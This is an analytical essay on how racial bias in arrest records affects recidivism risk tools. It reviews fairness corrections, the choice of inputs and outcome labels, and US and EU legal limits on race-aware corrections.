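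Such a survey might need only about 1,800 people. Suppose police catch 60 percent of white reoffenders and 69 percent of black ones, a ratio of 1.15. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 440 reoffenders of each race, or roughly 900 people of each race if half of them reoffend. Separate estimates for people with low, medium and high risk scores would require about three times as many people, and estimates for rare violent offences would require far more.

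Getting honest answers would be harder than getting a large enough sample. Beckett and colleagues cite a study of arrestees in which about half of those who tested positive for crack or heroin had denied using it. Drug tests could catch some false answers, but no such test exists for burglary or assault. For those crimes, researchers would have to compare the answers with a local survey of victims, which would at least include offences nobody reported to the police.

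## Do corrected tools predict reoffending more fairly?

Ideally, researchers would compare a corrected tool's scores with reoffending data that only such a survey could provide. Without one, they have tested corrected tools against arrest records, against artificial data whose true labels they know, or under a range of assumed recording errors. These tests show fairly convincingly that corrections can make a tool treat groups more equally. There is much less evidence that corrections bring scores closer to what people actually do, and the best of it comes from a task unrelated to crime.

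### Tests against arrest records

Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method on 7,918 people from ProPublica's COMPAS data. They compared it with an ordinary model and two other corrections. Post-processing trains an ordinary model and then gives each group its own cut-off. The penalty method adds a term to the training loss that increases with unfairness. In the table, "error" is the share of people whose recorded outcome the model predicted wrongly, and "gap" is how far the groups' rates were from the overall rate, in percentage points.

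| Method | Demographic parity: error | Demographic parity: gap | Equal opportunity: error | Equal opportunity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 31.5% | 20.5 | 31.5% | 23.7 |
| Post-processing | 32.5% | 2.0 | 31.6% | 2.6 |
| Penalty | 40.2% | 5.0 | 36.9% | 11.4 |
| Reweighting | 35.4% | 1.6 | 33.6% | 7.7 |

Reweighting almost eliminated the demographic parity gap but added about four errors per 100 people. Post-processing reduced the gap nearly as much and added only one error per 100. For equal opportunity, post-processing had both a lower error rate and a smaller gap than reweighting. The groups were black people, white people, men and women, so the gaps are not purely racial. Across five datasets and four fairness conditions, reweighting had the smallest gap in 15 of 20 comparisons, but in only two of the four for COMPAS.

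Post-processing requires each person's group as an input when the tool is in use, and most developers leave race out of their tools. When Jiang and Nachum withheld group membership from the finished model, reweighting still reduced the parity gap to 2.6 points, but the error rose to 42.6 percent. In ProPublica's two-year data, 45 percent of people had a new arrest, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be wrong for that 45 percent. If the rearrest rate was similar in Jiang and Nachum's data, their corrected model was hardly more accurate than that.

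A similar result occurred with a dataset of American communities, where the task was to predict which ones were in the top 30 percent for crime. Reweighting for demographic parity raised the error rate from 11.6 to 30.1 percent, about the same as labelling every community low-crime. A model that puts everyone in the same category always satisfies demographic parity, so a small gap between groups is an improvement only if the model can still distinguish between people.

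None of these figures measures how accurately the models predict reoffending. The parity gap depends on who gets a high score, not on whether those people reoffended. The error rate is measured against recorded arrests rather than actual reoffending, so even a model that predicted reoffending perfectly would appear to make mistakes.

The rise in error from 31.5 to 35.4 percent could be a real loss of accuracy, or it could even hide a gain. When two models disagree about a person, the one that matches the label is counted as right, so correcting a wrong label removes an error from one model and adds one to the other. The roughly four-point rise would disappear if 2 percent of people had wrong labels and only the reweighted model was right about them. Recording errors on that scale are plausible, but the data don't show that they occur where only the reweighted model was right, and errors elsewhere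 could make the true loss larger.

The equal-opportunity gap is easier to interpret because it is the same for reoffending as for rearrest if police miss reoffenders at random within each group. Post-processing would then be the best method for both. But the people police miss probably differ from those they catch, so the gap for rearrest is only a rough guide to the gap for reoffending.

### A test with known answers

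Jiang and Nachum could measure true accuracy in their experiment with handwritten digits because they had corrupted 20 percent of the training labels themselves. They trained a neural network with each method and scored the results against the correct labels.

| Method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, corrupted labels | 88.18% |
| Post-processing | 89.79% |
| Penalty | 94.05% |
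| Reweighting | 96.16% |
| Ordinary model, correct labels | 97.85% |

Reweighting recovered more than four fifths of the accuracy lost to the corrupted labels, which is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. But the researchers also gave the method the true share of "2"s, 10 percent, whereas a risk tool's developer doesn't know the true share of people who reoffend. An estimate based on the corrupted labels would have been about 28 percent.

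Digits are also an easier problem than arrests. Among pictures that look like a seven, about 80 percent still had the right label, so a model that learned the most common label would be correct. Reoffending is hard to predict even with perfect records, so label errors can more easily make the most common label wrong. In the earlier example, white defendants with a 60 percent chance of reoffending had only a 46 percent chance of a new arrest, so their most common label was "no new arrest" even though most of them reoffended. The digit test also didn't include groups of people, so it can't show whether reweighting makes errors more equal between groups.

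### Tests across a range of assumed errors

Fogliato and colleagues avoided the need for true labels by extending their sensitivity analysis to four classifiers built from the COMPAS data. They set each classifier's cut-off so that about 30 percent of people received high scores. They then asked whether any pattern of unrecorded reoffending among white defendants could make the error measures equal for black and white defendants.

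| Classifier | Can the measures be equal? |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, with 7 or above counted as high | Not at any α up to 0.2 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Not at any α up to 0.2 |
| Logistic regression with post-processing | Yes, if α is above 0.08 |
| Support vector machine trained for equal opportunity | Yes, if α is above 0.08 |

This is the most relevant evidence in favour of correction, because it concerns reoffending and doesn't depend on a single guess about the recording rate. If police catch every black reoffender, an α of 0.08 means they catch about 83 percent of white ones, so a black reoffender is about 20 percent more likely to be caught. With an α of 0.2, a black reoffender is about 50 percent more likely to be caught, and even a difference that large wouldn't make the two uncorrected tools fair by this standard.

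At an α of 0.12, the support vector machine came close to equality if a third of the hidden recidivists had high scores. That is about the same share as among defendants in general, and it is plausible because hidden recidivists probably score lower than the reoffenders police catch.

However, the two corrected classifiers could also be unfair at the same values of α if the hidden recidivists had different scores. If a black reoffender is less than 20 percent more likely to be caught, which is consistent with the evidence on arrests, the corrected classifiers cannot achieve full equality either. The comparison also doesn't show which classifier predicts reoffending best.

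Fogliato and colleagues also tried correcting the calibration test instead of the tool. They estimated how many reoffenders of each race police had missed, reweighted the COMPAS data using Natarajan and colleagues' method, and reran the regression test. COMPAS passed, as it had on the raw records. I give this result little weight because the estimates came from methods the same researchers had found unreliable.

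### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Critics argue that fairness constraints endanger the public. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2017. Suppose a county can detain 100 people before trial and wants to prevent as much crime as possible. It should detain the 100 people with the highest risk. If a fairness rule changes the list, it replaces at least one of them with someone less dangerous or equally dangerous.

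The logic is sound if the scores measure the risk of committing a crime, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that they measure the risk of arrest. If arrest records exaggerate black defendants' risk, the person who leaves the list may be no more dangerous than the one who replaces him, and a constraint that seems to reduce accuracy may improve it. They add that developers can usually find several models with about the same accuracy, some less discriminatory than others, so a fairer tool might be about as accurate even by the critics' own measure.

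Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument is right within limits that depend on the size of the recording error. They acknowledge that a constraint could overcorrect, but say it does not reduce safety if it removes no more than the bias in the arrest data.

The Broward County rates give a rough idea of when full demographic parity would do more good than harm. The recorded reoffending rate is 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, a gap of 12 points that parity treats as zero. If police catch every black reoffender, parity is closer to the truth than the raw records only if the true gap is less than six points. The true white reoffending rate would then have to be above 45 percent, so police would have to be at least 15 percent more likely to catch a black reoffender than a white one.

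In the earlier illustration based on the mix of offences, that difference was 31, 13 or 2 percent, depending on how much of the reoffending involved drugs. Parity would be better than no correction at 31 percent, slightly worse at 13 percent and much worse at 2 percent. At 13 percent, a partial correction would do better than either, but the developer would have to know roughly how large to make it.

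Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on arrest disparities to argue that fairness constraints would correct the scores. Those disparities are clearest for drugs, but by their account judges and parole boards ultimately care about violent crime. For assault and robbery, the FBI data suggest that police are somewhat more likely to arrest white offenders. If so, constraints that lower black defendants' scores could make a tool worse at predicting violence.

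### What their fairness experiments found

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a series of models on COMPAS data with different amounts of fairness adjustment. They compared the most accurate one with the one closest to demographic parity, using follow-up data on which people had a new arrest. These are the results for the 1,244 people in their test:

| Result | Most accurate model | Parity model |
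|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Others labelled high risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Recorded outcomes predicted correctly | 74% | 66% |

The parity model treated the groups alike by labelling 98 percent of people low risk. Labelling everyone low risk would have been right 65 percent of the time, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to tell people apart. (The article defines a "positive" as high risk in one place and low risk in another. The table uses the second meaning, because only that gives a believable rearrest rate, about 35 percent.)

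Errors in the arrest records are unlikely to explain the parity model's lower accuracy. Almost everyone whose label changed went from high risk to low risk. If some of them reoffended without being caught, the parity model was wrong about them too, so counting those offences could only make it look worse. It could match the accurate model only if at least 52 of the 441 people with a new arrest (12 percent) had committed no crime, and the accurate model had labelled all 52 high risk.

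Their experiment with equalized odds supports their view much better. The adjusted model predicted 75.9 percent of recorded outcomes correctly, compared with 76.5 percent for the unadjusted one.

| Measure | Unadjusted, black | Unadjusted, others | Adjusted, black | Adjusted, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 27% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| False negative rate | 24% | 50% | 51% | 72% |

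The gap in false positive rates fell from 17 points to 5 with almost no loss of accuracy, which is a counterexample to the claim that making a tool fairer must make it much less accurate. But the gap in false negatives fell only from 26 points to 21, and black people with no new arrest were still nearly three times as likely as others to be labelled high risk.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. The adjusted model labelled about half as many people high risk, so it flagged fewer people who had no new arrest but missed 110 more who did. A county that considers one kind of error worse would not regard the two models as equally good.

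### Does their racial gap measure recording bias?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate a racial gap of 12.42 to 19.01 percent between otherwise similar people. In one passage, they describe it as a gap in recidivism rates and suggest that it probably reflects bias in arrests. If the gap measured how much more often police catch black reoffenders than white ones, a developer could use it to correct rearrest data. In Broward County, where the rearrest rate is 31 percent higher for black defendants than for white defendants, this correction would imply that black defendants reoffend at a rate 10 to 16 percent higher.

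To get the estimate, they compared black people with everyone else in the COMPAS data, using three methods meant to isolate the effect of race:

- Weighting gives more weight to people who are unusual in their own group but common in the other. If black defendants are younger on average, for example, young black defendants count for less and young defendants of other races count for more.
- Matching pairs each black person with someone of another race who has similar characteristics, and drops people without a good match.
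- A causal forest, a machine learning method, sorts people into many small groups with similar characteristics and compares scores by race within each.

Weighting gave the highest estimate, 19.01 percent. The causal forest and one of three versions of matching gave the lowest, 12.42 percent.

But the outcome in all these comparisons is the COMPAS score. The dataset has 60,789 entries, a third each for the risk of missing court, recidivism and violence, and doesn't record whether anyone was arrested again. So the estimate is a gap in predictions, not in recidivism, and can't show whether black people are more likely to be caught for the same crime.

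The comparisons also leave out criminal history, the most obvious explanation for a gap in scores. According to the article, they hold it constant, but the listed variables are age, sex, marital status, language, legal status and similar facts, with nothing on prior arrests or convictions. Two people who match on all of these can have very different records, and COMPAS gives higher scores to people with longer ones. The gap would appear if police arrested black people more readily, if black people in the data had committed more crimes, or both.

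By the same methods, married people's scores were 31 to 33 percent lower than those of similar unmarried people, a much larger gap than the one for race. Police are unlikely to overlook married people's crimes on that scale. Married people may have shorter criminal records, or COMPAS may use information related to marriage. Race could be related to criminal history in the same way.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite another study that found a gap of about 11 percent between black and white defendants in how often courts hold them before trial. They call the similarity to their own result a strong but not conclusive indication that arrest bias explains that result. The similarity is weak evidence, because detention decisions differ from risk scores and both can depend on criminal history.

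### Whether models amplify the bias

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that risk models exaggerate the bias in their training data. In the COMPAS data, black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. When the researchers trained a logistic regression on this data, it labelled black people high risk 2.66 times as often as others.

This model appears to have learned to predict the COMPAS score, since the data contain no later arrests. Its accuracy was about 86 percent, whereas COMPAS predicts rearrest with around 65 percent accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that an imitation of COMPAS can be more unequal than COMPAS, but not that COMPAS is more unequal than the arrest data behind it.

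A simple cut-off could explain the amplification. Suppose 55 percent of black people and 45 percent of white people of a certain kind have high scores. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives everyone the most likely label will label all of the black people high risk and none of the white people, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Any tool that reports only "high" or "low" runs this risk, whether or not its labels are biased. A tool that reports the percentages would avoid it.

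The article also overstates the model's share of the bias in the predictions. It attributes 20.58 percent to the model and the rest to the data. But 20.58 percent is how much larger the bias is in the predictions than in the data, so the model's share is about 17 percent.

### Collecting more data

An agency might try to fix bias in its tool by collecting more records, especially on groups the tool predicts poorly. Li and colleagues tested this idea with methods that choose which people to label next. One method, fair active learning, picks people whose outcomes are hard to predict and whose labels are likely to narrow the gap between groups. Its developers used recidivism as a motivating example and tried the method on COMPAS data.

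Li and colleagues instead used census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year. To create a set of "true" labels, they changed some women's labels from low to high until women had the same share of high labels as men. They then trained models on the original labels, starting with ten people and adding up to 200 more, and scored the models against both sets of labels.

The models were more accurate for women than for men when scored against the original labels, and the gap shrank as the data grew. When scored against the simulated true labels, they were less accurate for women, and the gap widened because more data helped the models learn the error. The same pattern appeared in 1,471 tweets, where some annotators had wrongly marked African American English as offensive. Both tests are deliberately harsh, since the first assumes that the two groups' true rates are equal and the second uses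 the most biased annotator available for each tweet.

Errors in recorded reoffending could mislead methods that collect more data on whichever group has the lower accuracy. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS predicted correctly for 67 percent of white defendants and 64 percent of black defendants, so such a method would collect more data on black defendants. But suppose the records for black defendants were accurate, while 120 of every 1,000 white defendants had reoffended without it being recorded. If at least 76 of those 120 had low scores, COMPAS was actually less accurate for white defendants, and the method would be helping the wrong group.

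Besides adding label errors, Ceccon and colleagues trained models on the same seven datasets after removing some or all of the disadvantaged group. Removing these people did less harm than researchers usually assume, and often less than label errors, sometimes much less. This suggests that a county's money would be better spent on checking the outcomes of a few thousand people than on adding many thousands of unchecked arrest records.

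They also propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements meant to warn developers which datasets are likely to produce unfair models and whether a correction would help. The profile is easy to use because it needs no outside information. For the same reason, it can show that a model could easily learn a racial error in the labels, but not whether the arrest records contain one.

### From fairer scores to fairer decisions

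A corrected score helps a defendant only if it changes what the judge does. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges gave black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Judges also gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk, and they relied on the tool less over time. Stevenson and Doleac warn that reducing the bias in scores won't necessarily reduce the bias in how they are used.

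Facts about the cases that the study didn't measure could explain some of that racial difference, but it is large enough that a county testing a corrected tool should track sentences or release decisions as well as scores.

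## Should a tool predict something else, or use less information?

Reweighting and relabelling both depend on a guess about how much crime the records miss. A developer could instead drop an input that mostly reflects policing, or train the tool to predict an outcome that police record more evenly. Both have drawbacks, but in the United States they may be easier to defend in court than a correction based on race.

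### When less information predicts better

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model every available fact about a person can backfire when the model is trained on arrests. Developers often do this, expecting that useless facts won't affect the model's predictions. The paper's example, introduced earlier, is two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area.

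Suppose that half the people in each of two areas are frequent offenders, with an 80 percent chance of committing a crime in any two-year period. The other half are occasional offenders, with a 20 percent chance. Police catch 80 percent of offenders in the first area and 40 percent in the second. The table compares two men, one from each area, who have not been arrested in the past two years.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
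|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is a frequent offender | 30% | 43% |
| Chance of a crime in the next two years | 38% | 46% |
| Chance of an arrest in the next two years | 30% | 18% |

A model that uses area as an input will therefore rank the two men in the wrong order, while a model that leaves it out will give them the same score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem covers the general case. Let X be the inputs already in a model that predicts rearrest, and Z an input the developer is thinking of adding. Then:

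error with Z − error without Z = A − 2C

Both errors are average squared differences between a person's score and Y*, the true outcome. A is how much adding Z reduces the unexplained variance in rearrest. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's score and Y* among people with the same X. It is positive if those with higher scores from the fuller model also reoffend more.

A can't be negative, so Z makes predictions of reoffending worse unless C is large enough to offset A. If C is zero or negative, the developer should leave Z out. The opposite-signs rule follows when the score changes by a fixed amount for each unit of Z. If Z goes with more rearrest but less reoffending, or the reverse, among people with the same other inputs, the tool will predict reoffending better without Z.

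The theorem also implies that an input can do harm even if rearrest and reoffending both become more likely as it rises. Among people with the same X, let c be the change in the chance of rearrest for each unit of Z, and d the change in the chance of reoffending. A is then proportional to c² and C to c × d, so if c is positive, leaving Z out is better whenever d is less than half of c. But if police catch the same share of reoffenders everywhere, d is at least as large as c, and adding Z helps. In their supplement, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a similar result for random errors that are unrelated to the inputs.

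### Testing the rule

The researchers first tested the rule on an artificial population in which they controlled every relationship. Each person had values for neighbourhood policing, past and future behaviour, and past and future arrests, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The researchers varied β (beta), the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, and set the other links at 0.4. Adding neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrests but worsened predictions of behaviour when β was small.

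By their formulas, if neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, adding it to the model reduces the typical error in predicting arrests from 0.97 to 0.91 standard deviations but raises the typical error in predicting behaviour from 0.99 to 1.07. That is worse than giving everyone the average score, which would produce an error of 1.00. The signs are opposite only when β is below about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out is better until β reaches about 0.38. A developer who removed inputs only when the signs were opposite would therefore keep some that make predictions of behaviour worse.

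The second test used records of 25,918 felony arrests of black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simpler model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The fuller model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. Since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, the researchers simulated it:

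log odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ × high-policing area

Here ρ (rho) is the assumed link between the area and reoffending. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of reoffending is 43 percent outside a high-policing area. Inside one, it is 21 percent if ρ is −1 and 67 percent if ρ is 1. The simpler model had the higher AUC when ρ was negative, and the fuller model did once ρ was positive enough.

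The test uses real arrests, but the reoffending comes from a formula the researchers chose. It therefore shows what would follow from each value of ρ but provides no evidence about which value is right. The researchers also measured overall accuracy but not the racial gap in scores.

An agency can check half of the rule from its own files by comparing rearrest rates among people of the same age and record who live in different areas. The other half concerns reoffending, so the agency has to make an assumption about it or survey at least some of the people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest repeating the simulation under a range of plausible assumptions to see whether the best choice of inputs changes.

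The best evidence for leaving inputs out comes from healthcare, where researchers had data on the true outcome. They trained models to predict patients' medical costs, then tested how well the models identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases a year later. The model without past costs and demographic information identified more of these patients and enrolled more black patients, whatever the size of the care programme. The data were synthetic, to protect patients' privacy, but closely followed real records. A similar gain is plausible for recidivism risk tools, but it has not been proven.

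Many common risk tools already leave out location, so the rule may matter more for inputs such as employment. Criminal history accounted for most of the racial gap in PCRA scores, but the rule probably won't remove it, because it is likely to be associated with more reoffending as well as more rearrest. The rule also explains why adding race can backfire. If black people are more likely to be rearrested than white people with the same record but less likely to reoffend, race is related to rearrest and reoffending in opposite directions and should be left out.

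Even if a developer removes an input from a tool for good statistical reasons, a judge could still give weight to it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that the Bail Reform Act of 1984 lists employment and criminal history among the factors for federal judges to consider when setting bail.

### Choosing a different outcome

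A developer can also keep the inputs and change what the tool predicts. The table compares four outcomes it could predict, with rates from the PCRA study of federal probation where available.

| Outcome | Recording error | How common it is | Usefulness to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | Probably the largest racial bias, mostly because of drug arrests | 27% | Good for planning services, weak for judging danger |
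| Violent rearrest | Probably less bias, and perhaps in the opposite direction | 7% | Closest to what judges worry about |
| Conviction | Fewer false arrests, but also depends on prosecutors and courts | Rarer than arrest, and slower to appear | Firmer proof of a crime than an arrest |
| Self-reported offending | Includes crimes police missed, but people lie or forget | Unknown for people with risk scores | Closest to reoffending, but agencies rarely have it |

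Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the choice between the first two as one between plentiful and meaningful data. A defendant might be very likely to be arrested for drug possession but unlikely to hurt anyone. A tool that predicts any rearrest would give that defendant a high score, which a judge deciding on detention could easily misread.

Conviction is a less obvious improvement. Suppose two groups reoffend equally, and police catch 60 percent of reoffenders in the first and 50 percent in the second, so the first group's arrest rate is 20 percent higher. If courts convict 50 percent of those arrested in the first group and 60 percent in the second, 30 percent of reoffenders in each group are convicted and the bias disappears. If the courts' rates are reversed, 36 percent of reoffenders in the first group and 25 percent in the second are convicted, so the first group's conviction rate is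 44 percent higher. A developer would need to know which case applies before switching to conviction.

Self-reports would be the best outcome to predict if people answered honestly, but a model needs a label for each person, and national surveys like the ones Zilka and colleagues used only give rates for whole groups. The confidential survey proposed earlier could supply some individual labels, but probably only enough to check a tool trained on arrests, not to train a new one.

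### A cleaner label with fewer cases

The main cost of predicting violent arrests is that there are so few of them. Suppose two groups of equal size reoffend at the same rate, so the true ratio of their risks is 1. Police catch 20 percent more of the first group's reoffenders overall, but only 4 percent more of its violent reoffenders. These recording gaps are invented, but the arrest rates are the 27 and 7 percent from the PCRA study. An analyst who estimated the ratio from arrest data would get a figure in these ranges about 95 percent of the time:

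| People in each group | Ratio from any arrest | Ratio from violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.90 to 1.60 | 0.55 to 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 to 1.39 | 0.76 to 1.43 |
| 5,000 | 1.12 to 1.28 | 0.90 to 1.20 |

With 250 people in each group, the violent-arrest data could make the first group look anywhere from half as dangerous as the second to twice as dangerous. Data on arrests for any offense would usually give a more accurate estimate, despite their bias. With 5,000 in each group, the risk ratio estimated from arrests for any offense is precise but wrong, and the ratio estimated from violent arrests is much closer to 1. The two estimates have equal typical errors at about 550 people per group. A smaller bias in overall arrests, or a larger one in violent arrests, would raise that number.

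A real tool needs far more data than this because it has to estimate the effects of many inputs, not just one ratio. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System, now used across the country, on a sample of 452 defendants. At the rate in the PCRA study, about 32 of them would have been arrested for a violent offense. A county with a sample that small should probably not build its own tool for predicting violence.

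A reasonable compromise is to predict arrest for any crime except drug offences. This would remove the arrests with the clearest evidence of racial bias but keep burglaries and thefts, so the model would have many more cases to learn from than if it predicted only violence. Such a tool would suit decisions about public safety better than decisions about drug treatment.

### Whether changed labels are falsified data

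Some of these methods also raise legal questions. Jiang and Nachum warn that changing labels "can be interpreted as training on *falsified* data" and may be illegal. They cite a 2016 law review article by Barocas and Selbst, but no statute or court decision. The argument fits Kamiran and Calders's massaging method best. In the earlier example, the developer recorded new arrests for 30 white defendants who had none and erased the arrests of 30 black defendants. A defendant could reasonably object to a score based on arrests that never happened.

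Jiang and Nachum reply that reweighting leaves every record intact and changes only how much each one counts. This is an advantage for an audit, since anyone can check the training file against court records. But reweighting may affect the scores in much the same way as changing the records would. In the example, reweighing and massaging both left each group with the equivalent of 225 new arrests. Relabelling a training file also doesn't change anyone's actual criminal record.

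The two are also hard to distinguish. Jiang and Nachum point out that some methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss are mathematically equivalent to training on changed labels. Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss has a similar problem, because it counts a white defendant with a new arrest as more than one reoffender. A more serious legal objection is that relabelling and reweighting both use race to decide what to change.

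### Using race to set the weights

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution limits how government bodies, including courts and parole boards, can use race. When a government classifies people by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the policy to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) warned that courts would probably treat fairness corrections as "algorithmic affirmative action". It noted that case law on university admissions increasingly barred formal, numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further and ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*.

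The comparison with admissions is imperfect. A university that gave points for race treated otherwise identical applicants differently. Training weights apply to people in an old dataset, and the finished tool can give new defendants with the same inputs the same score whatever their race. Separate cut-offs for each race are much closer to the admissions case, so they probably carry more legal risk. Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that correcting a model for racial bias is not necessarily discrimination and should not automatically trigger strict scrutiny.

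Recent decisions have made that position harder to rely on. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, describe three developments from this year:

- In April, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which the Voting Rights Act can justify drawing electoral districts by race. It told courts to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination.
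- Five weeks later, a majority of the justices referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.
- In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidance on disparate impact in employment is unconstitutional. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one racial group more than others without sufficient justification.

Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an employer that finds a racial gap in its hiring model and retrains the model on reweighted data. They think a court could find the retraining discriminatory. Their main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better. They oppose this reading of the Constitution but think the Court is likely to move toward it.

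None of these cases concerned a risk tool, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts. Banks and colleagues note that judges could read *Ricci* narrowly, because the city threw out the results after candidates had spent months preparing. A county that corrects a tool before scoring anyone doesn't take away a result that someone earned.

The county's best argument would be that it is correcting a measurement error, not favouring a group. That argument would be much more convincing with evidence of how often police catch reoffenders of each race. Even this evidence might not be enough, because Banks and colleagues read *Callais* as allowing the use of race only to counter intentional discrimination. Reoffending can be recorded unequally without intentional discrimination, for example if police patrol an area more heavily because residents ask them to.

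Defendants who think a tool is biased face the opposite problem. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), as Nguyen and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect alone does not make a law unconstitutional. Challengers must prove discriminatory purpose, which *Beyond Intent*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes as a high bar. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. A county may therefore face less legal risk by leaving a known racial error in its tool than by using race to correct it.

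This makes race-neutral changes more attractive. A developer can drop neighbourhood, remove drug arrests from the outcome, or correct for different recording rates by offence and police district, all without using anyone's race. These changes may also fit the cause of the error better than one correction for each racial group. But their purpose could still matter in court. In *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, a Pacific Legal Foundation article, Culver (2025) objects to schools and government bodies using ZIP codes and income as substitutes for race. A county would be in a stronger position if it could show that dropping an input made the tool predict crime better.

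### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act is more permissive about the use of racial data. It bans tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Other tools that assess the risk of reoffending for law enforcement authorities count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

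These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, because amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the start date for this category of high-risk systems from August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amended Act lets providers process sensitive personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only when this is "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A European developer could therefore have a legal basis for calculating error rates by race, or even for setting weights.

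The Act doesn't settle which correction to use. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules leave "completely undefined" how a provider should show that it has done enough to find and reduce bias. A provider whose tool is trained on arrests could examine its data thoroughly and still not know how many offences the police missed in each group. Regulators could make the duty more meaningful by asking providers to report how their fairness results change under different assumed recording rates.
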